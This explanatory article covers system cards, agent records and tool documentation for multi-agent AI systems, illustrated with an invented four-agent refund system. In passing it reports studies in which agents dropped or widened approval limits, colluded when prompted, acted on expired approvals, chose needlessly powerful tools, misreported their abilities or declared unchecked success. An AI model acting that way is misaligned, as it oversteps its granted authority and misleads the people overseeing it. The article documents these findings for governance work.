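# System Cards and Ecosystem Sheets for Multi-Agent AI Systems

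## What system cards and ecosystem sheets are

A system card is a document that describes one AI system as an organisation runs it. For a system with several AI agents, the card lists the agents, what each may do, which tools they can call, how they exchange messages, where data goes and which decisions a person must make. An ecosystem sheet describes how agents from different organisations connect, the terms on which they interact, and what each organisation is responsible for. Both extend the short standard documents that AI researchers began to propose in 2018, mostly for single datasets and models.

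### Agents, tools and protocols

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts, observes the outcome, and repeats. A chatbot that answers a prompt once has no such loop. The model does the planning, while the software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so two agents running on the same model can have quite different powers.

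Those powers come mostly from tools. A tool is a function an agent can call to read from or change something outside itself, such as an order database or a payment service. Kantor (2026) notes in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that some tools are ordinary deterministic software, so their results can partly check what the model generates. For example, an order lookup returns the delivery date on file, even if the model had guessed a different one.

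A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or work products, or act on shared data. Two agents that never message each other still form a system if one reads a file that the other writes. The agents can also be copies of one design. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can run the same design several times, and that each running copy has its own context and behaves as a separate agent.

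Descriptions of such systems often mention two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced by Google, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent using A2A describes itself to others in a machine-readable file called an A2A agent card, which is much narrower than a system card despite the similar name. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most production systems use both protocols. That may overstate adoption. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and by mid-2026 had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

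### From datasheets to system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first of these documents, modeled on the datasheet that comes with every electronic component and gives its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because the exercise is meant to make the creators think. A datasheet describes a collection of data, so it does not cover the messages and records that agents produce for one another while they work.

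Model cards followed in the same year. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to publish one or two pages with each trained model, describing its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its performance for different groups of people. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. If four agents run on one model, a single model card covers all four, even if only one of them can pay out money.

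IBM researchers had by then moved from documenting models to documenting the services built around them. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) modeled *FactSheets* on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer reports its own tests of its product. They reasoned that customers buy a service, which may combine many models, and never deal with the models directly. A FactSheet therefore describes the service as a whole and does not record which component instructed which. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that when a whole service is tested, readers cannot easily separate evidence about the model from properties of the rest of the service.

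The name "system card" came from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed a page with a diagram of a system's components, links to each model's card, and a walkthrough of one example input. The diagram would include human reviewers and ordinary software as well as models. Meta (2023) released 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram. The proposal's main example is a content-ranking system, in which models pass signals to other models along fixed paths. These components do not choose their own actions or assign each other tasks, and the proposal has no entry for what a component may do or who may instruct it.

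AI laboratories then used the name for a different kind of document. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the release report for an image generator, credits both model cards and Meta's system cards as inspiration, but most of it describes risks, tests and safeguards. Later system cards have kept this focus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles harmful requests, how well it resists prompts written to get round its refusals, and how OpenAI monitors it for misbehaviour. A retailer that builds on the model will learn a good deal from this card, but the card does not cover the retailer's own tools, spending limits or approval rules, since OpenAI cannot know them.

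"System card" therefore has two meanings, which overlap somewhat. The DALL·E 3 card described a small system in which GPT-4 rewrote users' requests and separate classifiers screened the results. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on its always-on agents, "dots", to the Astra card. But the two kinds of card differ enough in purpose to need separate terms. From here on, "system card" means the record of one deployed system's agents, tools, message rules, data flows and human oversight. "Laboratory system card" means the report that a developer publishes with a model or product.

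No published standard appears to use the name "ecosystem sheet" as of December 2026. Here it means a record of how agents run by different organisations connect, on what terms, and who is responsible for what. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share rules, or no common authority exists. An ecosystem sheet becomes necessary in the second and third tiers.

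Documentation has only partly shifted from components to whole systems. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals from 2018 to 2023 and classed 41% as documents for data, 37% as documents for models and 19% as documents for systems. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that most published system cards focus on the model and omit the software around it, including access controls, data connections and logs. Even the paper's own proposal, the Hazard-Aware System Card, makes the description of a system's agents optional. Another recent format, the Policy Card (*Policy Cards*, 2025), is a machine-readable set of rules that an agent must follow. It can accompany a system card but serves a different purpose.

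### Why documents for single agents do not add up

Documenting each agent well does not replace a system card, as a scenario from Reid and colleagues illustrates. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot sends an accurate plain-text summary to a booking agent, but the summary does not include a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes, as is usually the case, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

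Neither agent obviously broke its instructions. The chatbot was supposed to relay the request faithfully and the booking agent was supposed to turn requests into bookings, and both did. A specification for one agent is in effect a promise that the agent will produce suitable output if it gets suitable input. Here the chatbot's output met its own specification but lacked details the booking agent needed. The missing rule, that a request must include an airport and a cabin class, belongs to the link between the two agents. In a second version of the scenario, the chatbot has to fill in a form with named fields, and the booking agent stops and asks if a field is empty.

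The booking agent was badly specified, and the instruction "never guess the airport" would have fixed the problem in this case. But writing that instruction required knowing what the chatbot tends to leave out, and neither agent's document includes that information. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also separates the agents from the system in its formal definition, which gives each agent *i* its own measure of success, *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the system a different one, *U*<sub>sys</sub>. High scores on every *u<sub>i</sub>* do not guarantee a high *U*<sub>sys</sub>.

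This point predates language-model agents. Gebru and colleagues observed that an electronic system may behave very differently from its components. Arnold and colleagues at IBM wrote that safe components can make an unsafe system, and that a safe system can contain unsafe components. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) restated the point for agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

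The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Another study it cites examined a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A third study compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent is therefore a weaker check on the first than two separate documents would suggest, and readers need to see which agents share a model.

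But if a third of failures come from miscoordination, most come from something else, so a good record for each agent remains essential. The system card can be short when a system leaves little room for failures between agents. Many of the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues heard about fit this description because they keep one agent active at a time and pass along the whole conversation at each hand-off.

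### The refund example

The following sections all use one invented example. A retailer handles 10,000 refund requests a month with four agents. Coordinator assigns work, Intake talks to customers, Evidence checks records and Payments issues refunds. The agents have four tools: customer messaging for Intake, an order lookup and a courier query for Evidence, and a refund tool for Payments. The courier query goes to a fifth agent, Claims, which belongs to the courier company. Refunds up to €100 are automatic, those above €100 and up to €1,000 need a person's approval, and only a person can issue larger ones.

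Suppose a customer writes that a €180 coat never arrived. Intake takes the message and Coordinator assigns the case. Evidence looks up the order and sends a courier query, which Claims answers. Payments prepares the refund, but €180 is over the automatic limit, so an employee has to approve it before the money is sent. Intake then tells the customer the outcome. At this volume, an error that affects one request in a hundred reaches about 100 customers a month.

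Recent formal work suggests how to divide up a description of such a system. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the agents, the operations they can carry out and the communication between them as separate components, so that a designer can change one without changing the others. It further divides communication into who can reach whom and what form a message takes. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* assigns each role a set of permitted tasks and defines message permissions with a function *C*(*i*, *j*, *t*), which equals 1 if agent *i* may send a message to agent *j* at time *t* and 0 otherwise. If the retailer wanted every refund to pass through Coordinator, it would set the value from Intake to Payments to 0. The function includes time because permissions can change during a run. A card for a working business also has to cover data, human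 decisions, outside parties and upkeep, which gives the eight parts below.

| Part of the card | What it records | Entry for the refund system (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and boundary | What the system is for and what belongs to it | Decides and pays refunds, 10,000 requests a month; Claims lies outside |
| Agents | One agent record each, with role and limits | Coordinator, Intake, Evidence, Payments |
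| Tools | Each function and the agents that can call it | Customer messaging (Intake); order lookup and courier query (Evidence); refund (Payments) |
| Messages | Who may send what to whom, and whether the receiver may treat it as an instruction or only as data | An answer from Claims is data for Evidence, never an order to pay |
| Data | What comes in, where it goes and who keeps it | Each courier query sends order data to another company |
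| Human decisions | Which actions need a person, and which person | Approval above €100 and up to €1,000; larger refunds made only by a person |
| Outside connections | Links to other organisations' agents, with a pointer to the ecosystem sheet | Evidence to Claims, through the courier query |
| Version and upkeep | Date, owner and the changes that require an update | New version whenever an agent, tool or limit changes |

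The courier query appears in three rows of the table because the retailer uses it as a tool, it carries order data out of the company, and another company's agent receives it. Other outside agents may be less visible. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer or supplier may be using one, which would add a member to the system that the organisation does not control. For example, some of the customers who write to Intake could be software agents.

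### Who reads the card

Readers bring different questions to such a document. A builder about to change Evidence needs to know which other agents rely on its output, and in what form. An operator who sees refunds going out twice needs to know which agent to stop and whom to call. An auditor checking a €640 refund from March needs to know who approved it and whether the system worked then as the card describes. The courier company, an outside partner, needs to know what the retailer's agent will send and what it will do with the reply. The customer without a coat wants to know why the retailer refused the refund and which person can review the case.

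Documentation has mostly been written for developers. In the 2024 review by Arnold and colleagues, developers made up 61% of the intended audiences, decision makers 16%, compliance officers 13% and end users 11%. Affected people were also an intended audience from early on. Mitchell and colleagues expected that someone harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy.

One document will probably not serve all five. The auditor needs the exact approval limits and tool permissions, but a fraudster could use them too. Someone who knows that refunds up to €100 go out without a human check could keep false claims within that limit. Procope and colleagues warned that details of how certain machine-learning systems work could help an attacker reverse-engineer them, and they suggested giving different readers different levels of detail. The retailer could write a full card for its staff and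 auditors, an ecosystem sheet to share with the courier company, and a page for customers that explains how it decides refunds and how to reach a person.

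## Setting the boundary and recording each agent's role

Whoever the card is for, its author must first decide what the system includes. The boundary separates the agents, models, people and services that an organisation runs from those it only depends on. For each part on either side, the card lists who can change it and who can stop it. This table lists those people for the invented refund system.

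| Part (invented) | Side | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, Intake, Evidence, Payments | Inside | The retailer's software team | The duty manager for refunds |
| Employees who approve refunds | Inside | The head of refunds | The head of refunds, by withdrawing the right to approve |
| The language model under all four agents | Outside | Its developer; the retailer only chooses a version | Its developer; the retailer can stop using it |
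| Claims | Outside | The courier company | The courier company; the retailer can only stop sending queries |

If Claims started returning wrong delivery dates, the retailer's staff couldn't repair it. They could only switch off the courier query and let Evidence work from the retailer's own order records.

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), a case study of an automated software operation with one human operator, gives a rule for faults at the boundary. Infrastructure is at fault only if a resource failed or did not provide what it was supposed to. If someone chose or configured the resource wrongly, the fault lies with the layer that sets up the agents' environment. By the same reasoning, the courier company is responsible if a courier query fails because Claims is offline, but the retailer is responsible if the query fails because the retailer entered an old address for Claims.

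Reid and colleagues distinguish between which agent caused an incident and who authorised that agent to act. The cause can be hard to find even with a complete log. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently read logs of failed runs and picked the agent mainly responsible and the step where the failure began. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sometimes no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Authorisation is easier to establish, because an organisation can name an owner for every agent in advance.

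### Finding agents nobody has listed

Anyone who draws the boundary from memory will probably miss agents. Low-code tools let staff build agents without programming, and some companies now have thousands of them, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026). Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, interviewed ten governance practitioners and domain experts at enterprises expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

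Nearly all the interviewees wanted, before anything else, an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. They also wanted a card for each agent, much like the agent record described below, and a dependency graph showing which tools and other agents each agent reaches, directly or through intermediaries.

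The survey covered controls other than inventories and cards. In it, 80.2% of respondents rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy critical or highly critical, 76.1% said the same of audit trails, and 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions highly critical. The evidence of demand for inventories and cards therefore comes from ten interviews conducted by a company that sells governance software. Elsayed and Jones also drew up a prototype card for a security-monitoring agent but report no test of whether it is useful.

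An agent missing from the inventory still needs a login, calls tools, and adds to the bill for model use. If someone built it on a company platform, the platform also has an entry for it. Staff can compare these records with the inventory and investigate any mismatches.

Suppose the invented retailer checks its order-lookup log for March and finds 11,400 lookups. Evidence made 10,000 of them, one per refund request. The other 1,400, many of them made at three in the morning, came from the login of an employee who had built an agent to summarise complaints every week. The agent would not have appeared on a list of software accounts, because it used a person's login. The retailer removes the agent's access, and the refund system still has four agents.

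The interviewees also worried about logins of this kind because agents usually run with their creator's access rights. A colleague without clearance for patient records can therefore reach them through an agent that a cleared employee built and shared. An inventory should record whose rights each agent uses.

### The fields of an agent record

An agent record is the entry for one agent in the system card. It begins with an identifier, which should match the agent's name in the trace (the log of what the agents did). *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fault in AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, that recorded one agent's messages under another role, so anyone reading the log would have blamed or credited the wrong agent.

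The accountable owner is the person or post that answers for what the agent does, and need not be the one who built it. A name can go out of date in many records at once, so it helps if each record links to a single register of people and roles, like the one in *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a planning format for agent projects.

The record should also name each agent's model, the model's version and the surrounding software. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. When prompts encouraged buyers in a simulated market to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. Changing the model can therefore change how an agent behaves even if its role stays the same. The surrounding software may matter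 as well, but the study ran each model in software that suited it and so could not fully separate the two effects.

The purpose field states what the agent is for and what it leaves to others. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* defines a role allocation failure as a case where a required role is missing, overconcentrated or held by an unsuitable agent. Vague instructions can also lead agents to take on too much or repeat each other's work. If Coordinator and Evidence both judged whether a parcel had arrived, the retailer could get conflicting answers.

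Each task needs a finishing condition, such as "done when the refund tool returns a payment number". Inputs and outputs should be listed for each task, since one agent may have several tasks with different inputs and outputs. For example, the Payments agent can prepare a €180 refund without an approval but needs one to issue it.

Limits of authority state what the agent may do alone, preferably in numbers. The right to delegate covers which tasks it may give to other agents, and to which agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped, narrowed or broadened price ceilings and approval requirements when they passed on part of a task. A record can guard against this by requiring the original limit to be passed on with the task as a separate value, not as part of a summary.

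The entry for the stop mechanism covers who can halt the agent, what that person has to do, and what happens to unfinished work. The mechanism should not depend on the agent's own judgement. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to put stop conditions and loop detectors outside the model.

The software's settings, and a test of them, are better evidence for these fields than the agent's own answers, because an agent can be wrong about its abilities. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, one agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could fetch pages with a script.

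### Autonomy levels

Scales of automation go back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, each named after the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with one agent and one request, without changing the model or tools. The table does the same with the €180 coat.

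| Level | User's role | How the agent works | Refund for the coat (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans and decides | An employee handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work; the user can take over at any time | The employee writes to the customer while the agent checks records |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice or preferences | The agent asks how long to wait for the courier's reply |
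| 4 | Approver | Asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | The agent prepares the refund and waits for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision; the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent pays, and the employee can read the log |

The level names are easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents these levels alongside another scale, named after the AI's role. On that scale, "AI as a consultant" is level 2, where the AI takes part only when a person calls on it. Feng's "user as a consultant" is level 3, where the agent leads. A record with only "consultant" in this field could mean either.

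Autonomy is separate from power in this scheme. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little ability to affect anything. The record therefore needs both an autonomy level and limits of authority.

One agent may need several levels because its freedom depends on the action. The Payments agent works at level 5 for automatic refunds and at level 4 for refunds that need approval. It has no level for the largest refunds because it may not issue them. An employee could not use an average of these levels to know when to step in.

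An agent can also have different levels of autonomy relative to different parties. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in a multi-agent system that is often another agent. Coordinator is the user of Evidence, and Evidence is the user of Claims. Claims does not become the user of Evidence by replying with a question about the parcel. Evidence might consult Coordinator regularly, at level 3, while employees can only observe it. The definition fits approvals less well, because the employee who approves the €180 refund did not request it from Payments. The retailer should note whose role each level describes.

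*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels for agents that companies build for themselves. Feng and colleagues also proposed using the levels in certificates, issued by an outside body, that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment, and a change to any of them would require renewal. The same rule suits a card, so the owner of Payments should review its autonomy level when it gets a new tool.

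To measure the level, they suggest first running the agent with no help, then adding user involvement until it passes a chosen success rate. However, an agent may get a low result either because its developers built it to wait for approval or because it could not do the task. The designed level matters more for the card, and the retailer can find it in its own software.

### Agents created during a run

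Some agents exist for only part of a run. An agent with a large job may start several helpers, which the card's author cannot list in advance. The card can instead contain a template for each kind of helper. The template consists of an agent record, the maximum number of helpers, a rule for the permissions they inherit and their lifetime.

A maximum team size is useful because larger teams are harder to coordinate. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, adding specialist agents frequently disrupted routing that had worked before. Lead agents also submitted their results before other agents had replied, and did so more often as teams grew.

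A safe rule is to give a helper exactly the permissions that both its parent and its template allow. Copying all the parent's permissions would repeat the problem of agents that run with all their creator's rights. When a helper's lifetime ends, its access should end along with its work, since some agents in the same runs acted on approvals that had expired.

In the normal refund system, no agent may start another. Suppose instead that the retailer allows Evidence to start helpers in December for orders that arrived in several parcels. The helpers' template permits order lookups but not the courier query, so no helper can send data outside the company. Evidence may run up to three helpers at a time, and each ends when it returns its result or after ten minutes. Each helper's identifier includes the case number and its parent's name, so the trace shows which agent started it.

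### Drawing the system at four levels

Lists of agents do not easily show how their work fits together. C4 is an established method for drawing software at four levels of detail. After several projects with industrial partners, Rausch and Wittek adapted it for agents in *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026).

The context level shows the whole system, its users and the external systems, with labelled arrows for what passes between them. The language model appears as a separate part, with its version if necessary. For the refund system, this drawing would show Claims outside the boundary.

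The container level shows the running software, the machines it runs on and the protocols that connect them, such as HTTP or MCP.

At the component level, the drawing divides the system's behaviour into agents and tasks. It shows what each task needs and produces, any shared memory, and the checks that work must pass. A "task call" marks where one agent gives a named task to another, and readers can open it to see the smaller task calls inside.

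The code level contains individual tool calls and the prompts sent to the model. A table separates the fixed part of each prompt, such as the role description, from the part that changes with the task.

Rausch and Wittek applied the notation to three systems. The first writes test scripts for a large older program. An agent drafts the code, a test pipeline runs it, and the agent uses the error report to fix it until the test succeeds. The second reconstructs the architecture of robot software from its source code. Its diagram uses an asterisk to distinguish a step that handles the components one by one from a later step that handles them together. The third estimates resale prices from photographs. One agent sends a query to separate eBay and Amazon research agents, then merges their results.

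They admit that the container level loses information about what passes over the connections. Deployment diagrams show machines and protocols, and they have no natural way to show exchanges between components on the same machine. A container diagram of the refund system could show which protocol Evidence uses to reach Claims but omit that the query carries a customer's order data. If the four agents shared a server, their exchanges might not appear at all. These details reappear at the component level.

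The notation also has no element for an accountable owner or a stop mechanism, so it cannot replace agent records. The evidence for it is its designers' experience, and they did not compare readers with and without the diagrams.

### How many failures come from unclear roles

The main evidence on why these systems fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They read 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. The human experts agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. A language model also annotated traces, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reuses the categories, cites 94% accuracy for the model against the experts' labels.

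System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures. An earlier version of the study called this group "specification issues" and put it at 41.77%, a figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes. The group is broader than its old name suggests, so the figure doesn't show that better role descriptions could prevent over 40% of failures. Disobeying the task specification makes up 11.8% of all failures and disobeying the role specification 1.5%. The other 30.9% consists of repeated steps, lost conversation history and failure to recognise when to stop. Even the 13.3% that involves disobeying a specification is an imperfect measure of bad documentation, since an agent can disobey a clear instruction.

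In one experiment, Cemri and colleagues wrote clearer role prompts for ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. Sebin and colleagues report that prompt changes improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as a fixed procedure for ending a task, improved it by up to 53%.

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full study with current ones. Sebin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original, applied its categories to 310 runs of an IT troubleshooting agent on three newer models. Agents often departed from the task specification and still found the right cause. Incorrect verification, where an agent declares success without properly checking, was the strongest predictor of failure. The article's closing summary is not quite consistent with this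 finding, because it lists the same fault among those a system can recover from.

Shekkizhar and colleagues used more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They identified 20 kinds of failure but made no claim about how common each is, so their study cannot update the 2025 percentages. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

Other researchers looked at bug reports and found a different mix of failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and 63% were of types missing from Cemri's categories. Many arose in tools, interfaces and infrastructure. The difference is partly due to scope, since the collection includes single agents, and developers may be more likely to report a crash than a confused agent. *Understanding Issues,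 Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* classed only 3.8% of the issues it studied as role problems.

Unclear roles therefore seem to cause a modest share of failures. The less obvious fields of an agent record, such as finishing conditions, task inputs and the stop mechanism, probably deserve at least as much care as the role description. A record alone also has no effect on agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents with a full directory of their peers often contacted none of them unless the task named the peer that held the missing document. The retailer has to copy the entries into the agents' instructions and also build the limits into the software.

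### Two records for Payments

Both of these records describe the same invented agent.

| Field | Vague record (invented) | Usable record (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Payments bot | payments-01, the name used in the trace |
| Accountable owner | Finance | Head of refunds; the deputy head during absences |
| Model and version | A leading language model | Model M, release of 3 November 2026, with instructions version 12; the other three agents use the same model |
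| Purpose | Handles payments efficiently | Pays refunds on cases that Evidence has checked; does not contact customers or check evidence |
| Tasks | Refunds and related work | Prepare a refund; issue a refund. Done when the refund tool returns a payment number |
| Inputs and outputs | Case information | Prepare: case number, amount and Evidence's finding in; draft refund out. Issue: draft, and approval if required, in; payment number out |
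| Limits of authority | Acts within company policy | Up to €100 alone; above €100 and up to €1,000 with a person's approval; never more than €1,000 |
| Right to delegate | As needed | None; may not start other agents |
| Autonomy level | Semi-autonomous | Towards employees: level 5 up to €100; level 4 above €100 and up to €1,000 |
| Stop mechanism | Can be switched off | The duty manager disables the agent's login to the refund tool; staff then check every refund without a payment number |

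The vague record is hard to challenge because it would remain true even if the retailer raised the automatic limit to €500 or let Payments start ten helpers. Each entry in the usable record could turn out to be wrong, so an auditor can test it, for example by trying to issue a €101 refund without approval in a test copy of the system.

The usable record also shows the duty manager that disabling the Payments agent's login prevents new refunds but does not recall money that has already left. When the login is disabled, a refund may already have gone through even though its payment number has not come back. If staff restarted the agent without checking for such refunds, it could pay some customers twice.

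## Recording the tools and who can reach them

An agent record lists the tools that the agent may call. Each tool also needs its own entry, because several agents may share it and its provider may change it without changing any agent. These are entries for two of the retailer's four tools.

| Field | Refund tool (invented) | Courier query (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and version | A payment company, version 4.2 | The retailer's software team, version 1.8; Claims supplies the answers |
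| Reads or changes | Sends the retailer's money to a customer | Reads delivery records; sends order data to the courier company |
| Reversibility | None once the money has left | Changes no records, but nobody can recall the data |
| Argument limits | At most €1,000 per order; an approval number once an order's refunds pass €100; pays only the card used for the order | Parcel number and postcode only |
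| Credentials | Login payments-01, valid only for refunds | The retailer's courier account, limited to delivery queries |
| Spending or rate limit | €20,000 a day in automatic refunds | 500 queries a day |
| Repeated calls | A second call pays again; check the case number first | Safe to repeat |
| Agents allowed to call it | Payments | Evidence |

Reversibility has its own row because a tool that changes nothing can still do something permanent, as the courier query does when it sends out order data. The argument limits apply to the whole order because, if the refund tool checked only the size of each payment, Payments could refund the €180 coat as two automatic payments of €90.

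The credentials row shows what the tool could do if its other limits failed. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a GitHub tool server that acted with all of a user's access rights. A malicious or compromised tool could use that server to copy text from private code repositories into public ones. The payments-01 login works only for refunds, so it would not allow anything similar.

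### What an MCP definition states

The card's author has to supply much of a tool entry. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software that connects an agent to it. In the current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a tool definition to include a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. A definition also has a plain-language description and may include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no field for the provider, version, credentials, spending limit or permitted agents.

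A tool's name is a weak identifier, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search" and the servers may also share a name. The card should therefore give the server's address along with the tool's name.

The input schema can hold some of the argument limits. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), schemas may now use every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, the language they are written in. The refund tool's schema could cap the amount at €1,000 and require an approval number for refunds above €100. It couldn't verify that a person had issued the number, so the tool would have to look it up in the retailer's approval records.

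The annotations include four true-or-false behaviour hints. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) described the hints and their defaults in a March blog post. The July revision lists no changes to the hints.

| Hint | Question it answers | Default if absent | Correct value for the refund tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No |
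| Destructive | If it makes changes, can they destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | No | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Yes |

The defaults describe the riskiest kind of tool, and they are also the correct values for the refund tool. Setting all four hints therefore gives a client no information beyond what it would assume without them. The hints are more useful for harmless tools, where a client that trusts a read-only hint can skip asking the user for confirmation.

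### What the hints do not guarantee

A hint is the server's own description of its tool, and the protocol does not check whether it is accurate. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Clients must therefore treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the maintainers advise using network controls or isolation where someone needs a guarantee.

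Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on the remote servers they could reach through the official MCP registry. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of them, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on each. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. Publishers declared a destructive operation on only 3.1% of the 98,291 tools.

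Even an accurate hint may have no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that run agents. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because the software either asked for approval anyway or ignored the hint. Thirty-two of the 41 had no approval step by default. The servers rarely made up for this, since an estimated 90% of destructive tools in the registry had no confirmation of their own, and most of the rest accepted a confirmation that the model could supply itself. A card that lists a tool as "destructive: yes" therefore also needs to record which software stops the call and whether the retailer has switched that control on.

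The hints also leave out what to do when a call gets no reply. Suppose Payments asks for a refund and the connection fails. Trying again risks paying the refund twice, as a careless restart would, and assuming success may leave the customer without it. Trofimov and Novikov identify a third error, in which the agent reverses a payment that never happened. They list eight kinds of error in all and find that the hints cannot fully express the safeguards against any of them.

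Repeated calls are common under the current specification because a client that loses its connection during a call must send the request again with a new identifier. The refund tool therefore cannot use the identifier to detect the repeat. A safer tool would accept a key, such as the case number with a payment count, and pay only once for each key. The card should state whether a tool has such a key, how staff can check the outcome of a call, and how they can undo it. The retailer's tool has no key, so its card includes an instruction to check the outcome of a call before repeating it.

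### Least privilege and the evidence for it

Least privilege means that an agent has only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines it at five levels: which tools an agent can see, when it may call them, what arguments it may use, what data it gets back, and what authority it can pass on. Payments should see only the refund tool and call it only when a case is ready, for that case's order and amount. The tool should return a payment number but not the customer's card details. Payments may not delegate its authority.

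The governance practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted "evidence of least privilege" on every agent's card. An instruction such as "use only the tools you need" is poor evidence. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could complete, and most sometimes chose a more powerful one. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the tested models chose more powerful tools much more often after a weaker tool had failed. An agent that avoids unnecessarily powerful tools in ordinary tests may therefore use them during an outage.

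Access settings outside the model are better evidence. An MCP server may return different tool lists for different logins, so an auditor can request the list with Intake's login and check that the refund tool is missing. A tool missing from the list might still accept calls, so the auditor should also try to call it with Intake's login and record whether the server refuses. A trace in which Intake never called the refund tool doesn't show that the server would have refused the call.

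The July revision also makes it easier to enforce these settings between the agent and the server. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header. According to the Model Context Protocol release post (2026), a gateway, which is a checkpoint for network traffic, can use that name to decide whether to let a call through. A server can also have clients copy some arguments into headers, but only text, true-or-false values and whole numbers. The retailer's gateway could therefore check refund amounts if the tool expressed them in whole cents.

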